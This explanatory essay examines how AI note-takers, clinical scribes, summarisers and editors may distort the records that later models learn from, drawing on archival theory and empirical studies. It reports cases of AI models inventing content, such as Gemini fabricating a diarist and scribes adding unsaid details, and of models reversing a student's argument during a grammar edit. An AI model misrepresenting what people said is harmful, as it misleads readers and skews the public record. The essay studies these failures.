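# How AI-Curated Records of the Present May Distort What Future Models Learn About Humanity

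## Archives, training corpora and the records that link them

A record is something people write or capture in the course of an activity and keep as evidence of it, such as board minutes, a nurse's notes or a will. An AI-curated record is one whose wording, retention or selection an AI system decided, wholly or in part. Such records are now common. Software takes notes at meetings and stores people's conversations with chatbots, and the companies that build language models use other software to select training text from web pages. Each of these steps can lose or alter some of what people said and did. If the losses fall more heavily on some people than on others, later models will learn a skewed picture of humanity. Archivists have argued for generations about how records come to favour some people, but part of the question is new, and machine-learning researchers can measure it.

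### From a meeting to a training corpus

OnBoard's *Recording Privacy FAQs* describe how a board can produce minutes with the OnBoard meeting software. A recording assistant joins the meeting, software transcribes and outlines the recording, and an AI tool drafts the minutes, which an administrator edits and finalises. The recording, transcript and outlines are then deleted together under the board's retention policy, and the finished minutes become the official record. If the AI tool left out a remark and the administrator did not restore it, the remark then survives only in the memories of those who attended.

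Boards have legitimate reasons to delete meeting records. *When every word is recorded*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, points out that one meeting may now produce a recording, a machine transcript, an AI-drafted summary and approved minutes, which can differ from one another. By deleting all but one, a board settles which version counts.

Whether any of this reaches a language model depends on the provider and on what the organisation publishes. OnBoard promises in its *recording privacy faq* that it never sends the recording to train a public AI model. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, reports for the Associated Press that some other companies use confidential meeting transcripts and recordings to train their models. Text can also reach a model through the open web. Open Council Network publishes AI summaries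 of council meetings online, with a warning that they may omit detail, merge topics incorrectly or state things that the source does not support. We can only assume that a crawler copies the summary of any particular meeting into a training corpus, but the assumption is reasonable because most training corpora consist largely of text from the web.

A dispute at a local council shows how hard it can be to tell which omissions from a record are due to people and which to AI. The AI-written web report *Resident questions why their public comment wasnt included in meeting minutes* describes a resident asking why the published minutes left out their statement. The clerk answered that minutes record actions and are not a transcript. An administrator named Funkhouser added that they typically list motions, seconds and decisions. The council approved the minutes. The report gives the administrator's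 surname but calls the resident "Speaker 1", and its account of the exchange includes nothing from the original statement. But people made the first omission, following a convention of minute-taking much older than AI. The report also published a complaint that minutes of that kind would probably have left out, and it refers readers to a video of the full meeting.

### How a language model learns from text

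A training corpus is the body of text from which a language model learns. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. The program repeats this across the corpus without comparing the text with the events it describes.

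Training pushes a model towards the proportions in its corpus, even if they differ from the proportions in what people said. Suppose a corpus holds many sentences beginning "Residents told the council that the new road was", and 90% of them continue with "welcome" and 10% with "dangerous". If the model gives "welcome" the probability q and "dangerous" the rest, its average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.9. If the minutes had left out half of the complaints and none of the praise, the same training would push the probability of "dangerous" down to about 5%.

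Real models are less crude than this example because they learn from context, so they can often state a minority view on request after seeing it fairly few times. Developers also train their models further on chosen examples and on ratings of answers, which moves the output away from the raw frequencies in the corpus. A group's share of the corpus is therefore a starting point for what a model learns about the group, but a poor guide to any single answer.

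### The archivist as keeper and as chooser

Archivists face the same problem of bulk as the builders of training corpora. Appraisal is judging which records are worth keeping, and selection is keeping some material and discarding the rest. Provenance covers where a record came from, who made it and in what circumstances, and who has held or changed it since. *What is Past is Prologue* (Cook, 1997), a history of archival ideas, traces the classic rules to a Dutch manual of 1898 by Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin. Archivists were to keep each creator's papers separate and preserve the order in which the creator had filed them, since a reply makes more sense beside the letter it answers. Archivists still disagree about how broadly to define provenance, but few would abandon it.

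The English archivist Sir Hilary Jenkinson concluded from these rules that archivists should not choose which records to keep. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) explains his reasoning. In his view, records are good evidence because people made and kept them for their own business, not for future historians. An archivist who picks out the "important" ones spoils that impartiality and cannot know what later researchers will want. Jenkinson therefore left destruction to the administrators who had created the records, and made archivists responsible for protecting whatever remained. He took this position knowing that the First World War had produced records about equal in bulk to everything the Public Record Office in London then held. According to Tschan, German bombs later destroyed 60% of those wartime records in the Blitz.

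Theodore Schellenberg, at the National Archives in Washington, had too many records to exercise this restraint. The institution began in 1934 with a backlog of about a million metres of federal records, by Cook's account, and by 1943 the backlog was growing by 600,000 metres a year. Schellenberg (1956) argued that no government could pay to keep everything, and that scholars would be overwhelmed by the volume if one did. He concluded that archivists had to choose. In his scheme, records have a primary value for the agency that made them, which fades as the agency finishes with them, and a secondary value for everyone else, either as evidence of how the agency worked or as information about the people and conditions it dealt with. Jenkinson called these ideas on selection "dangerous".

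Both positions have problems in their pure form. Cook objects that Jenkinson's rule would let a president such as Richard Nixon destroy any records that looked bad. Schellenberg's successors relied so heavily on what academic historians wanted that the American archivist Gerald Ham compared the archivist to a weathervane. Cook concludes in *The Archive(s) Is a Foreign Country* (2011) that appraisal determines "who will have a continuing voice and who will be silenced", and that archivists help to create the archive they claim only to look after. This seems right once there is more paper than anyone can store or read, because somebody then has to choose what to keep, and Jenkinson's solution only hands that choice to the creator of the records.

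A board that deletes its recordings is acting much as Jenkinson recommended, since the creator of the records decides what to keep, for its own reasons. But he argued that the surviving records could be trusted because they grew naturally out of the work they documented. That argument is weaker when a general-purpose model, which learned its phrasing from other people's text, writes the first draft.

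Schellenberg wrote in 1956 that no technique would "reduce the work of deciding upon values to a mechanical operation". That is more or less the job of a quality filter, the rule or classifier that decides which documents enter a training corpus. He could not have considered software that reads every page, so the remark settles little by itself. His view of consistency holds up better today. *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) argues that complete consistency between archives is undesirable as well as impossible, because when judgements differ, one archive preserves what another throws away.

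### Where silences enter

An archival silence is the absence of people or events from the surviving record, whether by chance, neglect, force or choice. The best-known account of how silences arise comes from Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, a book first published in 1995 and concerned largely with the Haitian Revolution. Silences enter history at four moments:

1. fact creation, when someone makes a source;
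2. fact assembly, when someone makes an archive;
3. fact retrieval, when someone makes a narrative out of the archive;
4. retrospective significance, when a society settles what the narrative amounts to as history.

Power operates from the first of these, since "the production of traces is always also the creation of silences". A clerk who writes down a motion but leaves out a comment creates both a trace and a silence.

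Trouillot warns that the four moments are conceptual tools that overlap in real time and do not describe how any one history came about. The same caution applies when using them to describe how records reach a language model. An assistant's summary belongs to fact creation, while deletion and corpus filtering belong to fact assembly. A model's answer to a question about the past resembles retrieval, but training has already mixed the model's sources together, which historians do not do to an archive.

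It helps to keep the moments apart because their remedies differ. One chapter of Trouillot's book recovers the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the revolution and whom later historians had forgotten. The evidence was thin, but it was already in the papers Trouillot studied and needed only a new arrangement, which would not have helped if nobody had written anything down.

Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) studied a recoverable silence in the Dutch National Archives, which hold about 10,000 wills, on 53,370 pages, of people who served the Dutch East India Company, the trading company that ruled parts of Asia. In the nineteenth century, Dutch archivists compiled an index of names to the wills. They listed only the European men who had made them, leaving out wives who had made wills jointly with their husbands, as well as the local and enslaved people who appear throughout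 the documents as beneficiaries, concubines, creditors or property. Luthra and colleagues labelled some 68,000 items in the digitised text so that researchers can train software to find the people missing from the index. Machine learning is undoing part of the silence that the archivists created, which is possible because the wills themselves survived.

Original records often do not survive. The South African archivist Harris (2002), in *The archival sliver*, calls what an archive holds a "sliver of a sliver of a sliver", because people record a fraction of what happens, a fraction of those records outlasts neglect and destruction, and archivists keep a fraction of that. Harris adds that even the records they keep are seldom fully described. South Africa's National Archives aimed to preserve 5% of the records that the state generated. In 1993, as apartheid was ending, the headquarters of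 the National Intelligence Service destroyed an estimated 44 tons of paper and microfilm within about eight months. That year, Harris and some colleagues discovered that state offices were destroying classified records under an official authorisation. When the director of archives did not intervene, Harris leaked the authorisation to the press and then to Lawyers for Human Rights, whose court challenge ended in a settlement that put the disposal of such records back under the Archives Act.

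### What machine learning could borrow

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) proposes that machine learning researchers learn from how archives collect material. It places ways of collecting data on a scale from "laissez-faire" to "interventionist". Mass web crawls, which take what is available, are at the laissez-faire end. Curated archives, where trained staff judge each acquisition against a stated purpose, are at the interventionist end. Community archives, in which people decide how to represent themselves, lie in between. Jo and Gebru do not hold that one point on the scale is best for every purpose, but they argue that collecting with too little intervention copies two kinds of bias into the data. Historical bias reflects real inequality, such as a country's lack of women presidents. Representational bias is a gap between the world and its digital record, such as the one left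 when Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War.

They suggest that each dataset have a mission statement defining whom and what it should cover, so that its makers collect data to meet that goal instead of taking whatever is easy to download. The makers should also record what they add and remove, and more than one layer of people should supervise the work. Institutions could share the cost through consortia, and data collection could become a full-time profession with an enforceable code of conduct.

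Archival procedures are useful because they make choices visible and open to challenge, but they do not ensure that the choices are fair. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archives served governing elites for most of their history and began documenting ordinary people's lives in earnest only with the social history of the 1960s. Harris's South African example is stronger evidence of this limit, because the State Archives Service had trained professionals and formal appraisal, yet all seventy of its professional staff in 1990 were white.

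Training corpora also differ from archives in their purpose and in what they record about each document. Archives exist to preserve memory and authentic evidence, while people who build corpora judge documents by whether they help a model perform well. An archive keeps the original alongside the papers it arrived with and records who made it. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) note in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that a corpus holds a copy of the words, usually with little or no information on where they came from. A historian who distrusts a document can look at who wrote it and for whom, but a model trained only on the text has much less information for judging it.

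Archivists usually destroy the files they reject, but a quality filter leaves a rejected web page online, where the next developer can collect it. Losses from filtering are therefore reversible in principle, as the Dutch index was, as long as somebody keeps the source, whereas a deleted recording can't be recovered this way.

### The arithmetic of a retention chain

Suppose that people belonging to some group make a share s of all the statements in a society, and that a statement passes through n stages on its way into a corpus. At each stage a fraction r of the group's statements survives. The group's final share is then proportional to its initial share times its retention rate at every stage:

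**final share = (s × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) ÷ (the same product, added up over all groups)**

Of the two biases that Jo and Gebru describe, historical inequality belongs in s because it affects what people are in a position to say or do, while gaps between the world and its record belong in the r's.

If a group makes 10% of statements, and its statements survive each of four stages at 0.8 times the majority's rate, its share of the surviving statements falls to about 4.4%. Its weight drops from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.041, relative to 0.9 for the majority, and 0.041 ÷ 0.941 is about 4.4%. All of these numbers are illustrative. The table starts with 100,000 statements and assumes that half of the majority's statements survive each stage.

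| Stage | Group's statements | Majority's statements | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10.0% |
| After stage 1 | 4,000 | 45,000 | 8.2% |
| After stage 2 | 1,600 | 22,500 | 6.6% |
| After stage 3 | 640 | 11,250 | 5.4% |
| After stage 4 | 256 | 5,625 | 4.4% |

An auditor who examined only one stage might well let it pass, but together the stages cut the group's share by more than half. To restore the original 10% at the end, a corpus builder would have to give each surviving statement from the group about 2.4 times the weight of one from the majority. Reweighting can't restore the share if the rate at any stage is zero, because none of the group's statements would survive.

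An archive that kept a random 5% of everything would not change each group's expected share of what survives, but it could still lose small groups by chance. If a group had only ten records, all of them would be lost about 60% of the time. The same calculation shows the value of Schellenberg's disagreeing archives. If ten archives each keep 5% of records and choose independently, a record has about a 40% chance of surviving in at least one. If all ten apply the same criteria, the chance falls to 5%.

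The formula can also overstate a group's losses. It is correct only if each rate is measured on the statements that reached that stage, and researchers usually measure stages separately, on different material. Suppose a fifth of the group's statements are in a dialect that every stage rejects, and the rest are kept at the same rate as the majority's. The first stage removes all the dialect statements, so later stages don't reduce the group's share any further, and it ends at 8.2%. Someone who tested each of the four stages on fresh text would measure a relative rate of 0.8 each time and predict a share of 4.4%.

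A chain of retention rates does not account for two effects. First, a summary can keep a statement but change its meaning, which leaves the count the same. Second, AI systems add text as well as remove it. If they added as much text as had survived from people, and none of it contained the group's statements, the 4.4% in the example would fall to 2.2% even if no more records were lost. Training later models on text from earlier ones can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations.

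## What changes when an assistant writes the record

An AI assistant can change a record by summarising what other people said, as a meeting note-taker does, or by editing what one person wrote, as when someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter. Summaries usually go wrong by leaving things out. An edited text tends to keep its topic and length, but its meaning can shift. Researchers have measured both effects, but they haven't always compared the results with what a person would have done with the same material. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the distortion AI caused.

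### Why summaries keep the common points

Suppose 300 residents each send a council 50 words about a new road, and the council wants a 300-word summary, one-fiftieth of the original length. If 120 residents complain about noise, each in their own way, one 15-word sentence can cover them all. It also takes 15 words to report one resident's objection that the road will cut off the only step-free route to a clinic. Anyone trying to cover as many residents as possible will mention the noise and may well leave out the clinic. The same trade-off applies whether a careful human clerk or a language model writes the summary.

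Random selection also favours common points. If the writer fills ten slots by picking submissions at random, a point that 30% of residents made has a 97% chance of appearing, compared with 18% for a point that 2% made. A writer who instead lists the ten most common points will always leave out the rarer point if at least ten others are more common. A fair share of the space for a 2% view would be 2%, which is less than a sentence in a short summary, so the view is often left out.

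The format also affects what stays in the record. The meeting note-takers that Bussewitz describes deliver a recap of key points and a to-do list within seconds of the end of an hour-long call. Neither has an obvious place for a doubt that someone raised but no one acted on.

### Minority opinions in summaries of public debate

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how much worse minority views fare in summaries by language models. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping. Five language models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5, partly on how well it represented that view. The researchers named the collection DeliberationBank and used most of the human ratings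 to train a small scoring model, which then scored summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

To test how well summaries represent minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 new participants about tariff policy and another 1,000 about how AI is changing their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Summaries from all 18 models represented those who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split participants at random instead, the gap shrank to 0.001 or 0.002, so group size does not explain it.

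The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who held them thought so. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. The two methods identified mostly different people. One participant, who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, believed few others felt the same way, though many did. Another praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race and didn't realize this view was unusual.

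A gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point on the 1-to-5 scale that the human raters used. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in their overall scores. So on tariffs, holding a minority view could disadvantage a participant about as much as having the weakest model write the summary instead of the best.

These scores come from the trained scoring model, whose correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose language models did worse as judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4 on any measure, so a council that asked a chatbot whether its summary was fair would get a weak check. The researchers also had no summaries written by people, so the gap they found could be due to AI or to compression.

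### Omissions and errors in clinical notes

Individual errors are easier to examine in medicine, because a doctor can check an AI note against a consultation that ended a few hours earlier. AI scribes listen to the consultation and draft the note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a staged consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then settled on a wrist brace. The scribe recorded the thumb splint as applied. Sebastian Fox and colleagues found this error when they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. A transcript would have kept both remarks, but the scribe had to determine which treatment the clinician had chosen.

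In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the checked drafts. However, 18% left out something the physician would have included, such as a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The scribe added something nobody had said in 11.5% of the checked drafts, and in 9.3% it misused something somebody had said, as when it listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Some drafts had more than one kind of error. The physicians judged that 5.3% of the checked drafts contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it.

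Physicians' editing determines how many of these errors reach the final record. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 15% unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. A good draft needs few changes, so light editing doesn't prove careless reading. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, and the quality of the drafts probably didn't vary that much. The physicians were volunteers, which may make the results look better. Omissions were counted only when the physician would have written down the missing information, so the count excludes anything that both the physician and the software would leave out.

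*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that omissions are the most common error in other studies as well. The nursing researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that omissions are also harder to spot than inventions, because the rest of the note still reads coherently, and that a scribe can only document what somebody says aloud. If a doctor notices a tremor and doesn't mention it, the tremor will not be in the draft.

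#### Scribes against clinicians

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five staged primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI, and the clinicians scored higher in all five cases. In a case of back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. The gap was smaller for chest pain, at 42.2 against 34.8, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The scribes scored furthest below the clinicians on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, and they performed poorly when there was background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

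A smaller comparison, by contrast, favored the AI notes overall. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares a clinician's note with an AI note for each of 18 outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

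The results may conflict more because of the clinicians' working conditions than because of the software. In the veterans' study, clinicians wrote from a recording, with no patient present and none waiting. The outpatient notes show what clinicians produce on an ordinary working day. Both results would make sense if AI scribes usually write worse notes than attentive clinicians but can write better ones than busy clinicians, though eighteen pairs of notes are too few to settle the question.

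Neither study scored AI drafts after clinicians had edited them, and those are the notes that matter most for the record. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a trial with medical students, comes closer. Forty-seven first-year students wrote a note on a practice consultation, then saw an AI version and revised their own note as they saw fit. Overall quality hardly changed. Only the description of the patient's main complaint got worse, probably because the AI notes were so concise. Only 8 of the 47 said in that part how long the symptoms had lasted. Apparently, people can drop a detail from their own note after seeing an AI draft that omits it.

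Better equipment can reduce some of these errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* uses simulated interviews about patients' medicines to test a scribe that works from both video and sound. The scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items wrongly, or about 2%, and only ten of those errors were omissions. A list of medicines is easy to check, though, since everyone agrees on what a complete one looks like.

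### Notes on people in care

Social workers' notes contain more judgement and more of a person's life story, so it is less clear what a complete note would include. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts 85 local authorities in Britain that use AI transcription tools for social care. CARE (2026) cites this figure along with reports of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The institute's research drew on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 authorities, and Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that many of them welcomed the tools for the time they saved. Interviews like these show that serious errors occur but not how often.

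An error that falls mostly on one group skews the record of a whole population, while a false warning about one person may not. Lepone (2025) reports on a study by Rickman, who tested AI summaries of care records for gender bias. Google's model Gemma mentioned mental and physical health significantly more often in its summaries about men. It also presented women's health problems as less severe and sometimes left out details of what women needed. A social worker reading one of these summaries would have no reason to suspect bias, because it becomes visible only when someone compares many of them.

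### Summaries of research

Scientific papers are convenient for studying summaries because the original stays available and experts often write summaries of their own. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the papers and abstracts behind them. They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a finding:

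- It drops the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general.
- It moves the result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a result into a recommendation.

The first was the most common. In an invented example, "the drug helped 60% of participants" might become "the drug helps patients". The record then omits the 40% whom the drug did not help, though it contains no false statement about them.

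Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they stated the results. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a loss comes from the model rather than from compression, because the experts had to compress the articles too.

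This problem does not affect every model. The comparison with experts included only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek. In the larger test on abstracts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, but none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Broad conclusions were 76% less likely when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90%. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are out of date. The variation between models probably matters more for the future, because it means overgeneralising is avoidable.

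### When a model edits what a person wrote

An editor starts with a finished text and could leave nearly all of it alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised using an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

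The researchers first turned every draft into a list of numbers, using software that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. Word counts show the same pattern. The students typically changed their use of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech by less than 5%. In a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, replacing "I" and "my" with impersonal statements.

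Narrower instructions helped less than one might expect. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models still removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, they sometimes changed an essay's argument. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and said that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Someone who read only the edited version would think the student supported the technology but wanted to wait a little.

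The models changed the emotional tone of the essays even more when their prompts left out the expert's comments. This suggests that the comments, if anything, limited the changes, although some concerned the essay's claims and evidence and could reasonably have been read as a request to edit more than grammar. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All three are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones may follow a narrow instruction better. All 86 essays were also about self-driving cars, and a shift in favour of them is weak evidence of how the models would change an essay on, say, abortion.

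#### The essay trial

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use the small model GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without AI. The other half had it write much of the text. Among these heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

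The 68.9% is a relative increase, so it would describe a rise from 20% of essays to about 34%. It also rests on only about 27 heavy users. The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more inclined both to hand over the work and to accept a neutral essay. The experiment with the students' essays avoids this problem because the models revised every essay, so it is the better evidence that models shift what a text argues.

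#### Reviews at a scientific conference

To test whether people take more care when their reputation is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference where senior colleagues can see who wrote each review. Detection software had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference did not allow it. The researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human and one AI-generated review. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, and the AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work.

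The AI-written reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.) Both reviews are of the same submission, so differences between submissions can't explain the gap, but it might arise because reviewers who hand their reviews to a chatbot are more lenient or less interested to begin with.

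### When a model drafts the comment

Some people have a model write the whole text, rather than summarise or edit an existing one. In the United States, federal agencies must invite public comments on proposed regulations and respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. They then gave language models 558 sets of proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. The table shows the share of each group's claims that were of a given kind. The AI figures come mainly from GPT-5-mini.

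| Kind of claim | Human comments | AI-drafted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Argues from procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Asks the agency to modify the rule | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the rule outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The AI comments were fairly convincing in style. Between 65% and 80% of their stylistic features matched something in a human comment on the same rule, but only 18 to 30% of their claims did, depending on the model. People concentrated on the parts of a rule that affected them and commented on about 46% of its provisions, while the models commented on 78 to 99%. Most models agreed most with comments from government bodies or industry and least with those from labour unions. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance but did little to make it raise the points that unions raise.

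The models drafted these comments from the proposed rule alone, with no user to tell them about a farm or a sick child, so the comments don't show that AI deleted people's experiences. A model has no such experiences of its own, and inventing them would have been worse than leaving them out, so 0.8% is a respectable figure. A person who gives the model a story and insists on keeping it might get a very different comment. Spangher and colleagues found some support for this when they let GPT-5 draw on facts from other people's comments. The share of its claims that matched human ones rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, more than any instruction to play a role achieved.

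The risk is that people will ask a model for a comment without telling it anything. The public record would then contain many fluent objections to deadlines and definitions, under the names of people who had something else to say. This could affect the law itself, because when a comment concerns a provision that an agency later changes or adds, the agency takes up the commenter's wording directly in 11 to 26% of cases. At least seven federal agencies also report using AI to help analyse comments, so one model may summarise what another drafted.

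### Human note-takers omit things too

The obvious objection is that records were never complete. The council clerk who left out a resident's statement was following an old convention, without any software. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* cites a finding that 100% of patient presentations in intensive care had omissions under existing practice. The outpatient clinicians' notes were less thorough than the AI notes. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that scientists and reporters often exaggerate findings, and by their measure 54% of the original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion.

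As a defence of AI notes taken one at a time, the objection is largely right. A patient may well be better off with a scribe's draft than with three hurried lines from a tired doctor. It works less well for the record as a whole, because what matters there is whether the errors cancel out. Suppose each record misstates the share of people who hold some view. Part of the error, b, is common to all the records, and the rest varies independently from one to the next with a standard deviation of σ. Averaged over N records, the result is:

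**expected squared error = b² + σ² ÷ N**

Suppose human note-takers are erratic but have no common bias, with σ at 20 percentage points and b at zero. A single human record is typically off by 20 points, but the average of 10,000 is off by only 0.2. Suppose an AI system is steadier, with σ at 5 points, but consistently understates the view by 2. A single AI record is typically off by about 5.4 points, but the average of 10,000 is still off by 2, ten times as much as the human average, and adding more records would not reduce that error. These invented numbers illustrate how an assistant can improve almost every individual record and still make the average less accurate.

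People share biases too. The Dutch archivists who listed only European men in their index of wills all erred in the same direction. The question is whether AI systems have a larger common error than the people they replace, and the evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The best evidence is the experiment with the students' essays, in which the models' revisions moved in a similar direction while people's revisions varied. All 18 models in the DeliberationBank test represented self-described minorities less well, but the test had no human summaries for comparison. The results on research summaries are partly evidence against a common error, since Claude models largely avoided an error that was frequent in other models.

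Using many different systems would therefore help, provided they really are different. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 AI scribes in use in England's health service, but these could easily depend on a handful of underlying models. However, a developer who knows about a shared error can correct it everywhere at once, while retraining every council clerk in a country would take much longer.

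The scale is new as well. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a single rollout in which AI scribes assisted with more than 300,000 consultations in ten weeks. If the 18% omission rate from Davis applied there, about 54,000 of the drafts would have lacked something a physician wanted. The paper also reports that a Dutch scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. An error that obvious does little harm to the record because any reader will catch it, but a missing sentence about fatigue is more likely to go uncorrected.

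People need the original to find what a record leaves out. Abdulhai and colleagues had the students' first drafts, and the veterans' study had recordings. But some clinical scribes keep no audio, and boards may delete a meeting's recording once the minutes are final. Without the recording, nobody can measure what the summary left out, even if they later learn that the software was biased.

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) shows why original records matter. Sand, a historian, teaches with the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl who read about the 1944 battle of Saipan in a newspaper and hoped to be as strong as the women who had died there. When Sand asked Google's Gemini about the diary, it described a typist living on Saipan who moved from pride and duty to disillusionment, and whose diary opened with a line that popular accounts attribute to an unidentified soldier.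 The diary is not online, so Gemini was inventing a diarist rather than summarizing the real one's words. The invented diarist fits the usual English-language story of Saipan much more closely than the schoolgirl does, and Sand could recognize the invention only because the girl's family had printed her diary in 2019.

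## What assistants and their providers keep

At first, a chatbot conversation leaves a fuller record than most meetings do, because the provider stores every word both sides typed. An assistant log consists of that text and any notes the assistant made about the user.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to look after her father, who has dementia. The provider keeps the transcript, at least for a while. The assistant may save a note that she is a carer, for use in later conversations. If her settings allow it, the provider may train a new model on the transcript, and its analysts may count it among several thousand conversations about elder care. The transcript is the most detailed of these records, but she can delete it, and the count will probably outlast it.

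### How long a conversation lasts

The three largest American providers set out their rules for consumer accounts in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Up to five years in de-identified form, if the user allows training | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
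| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, with security, legal and other exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with security, legal and other exceptions | Gone, except that chats read by human reviewers stay for up to three years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days, no training | No training | 72 hours, no training |
| Training on other consumer chats | Depends on the user's settings | If the user allows it | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on |

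Business accounts work differently. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on data that other companies' software sends to its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states the same policy for its commercial products. For work and school accounts, Google leaves the activity and retention settings to the organisation's administrator. OpenAI saves business chats indefinitely by default, even when it doesn't train on them, though the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more.

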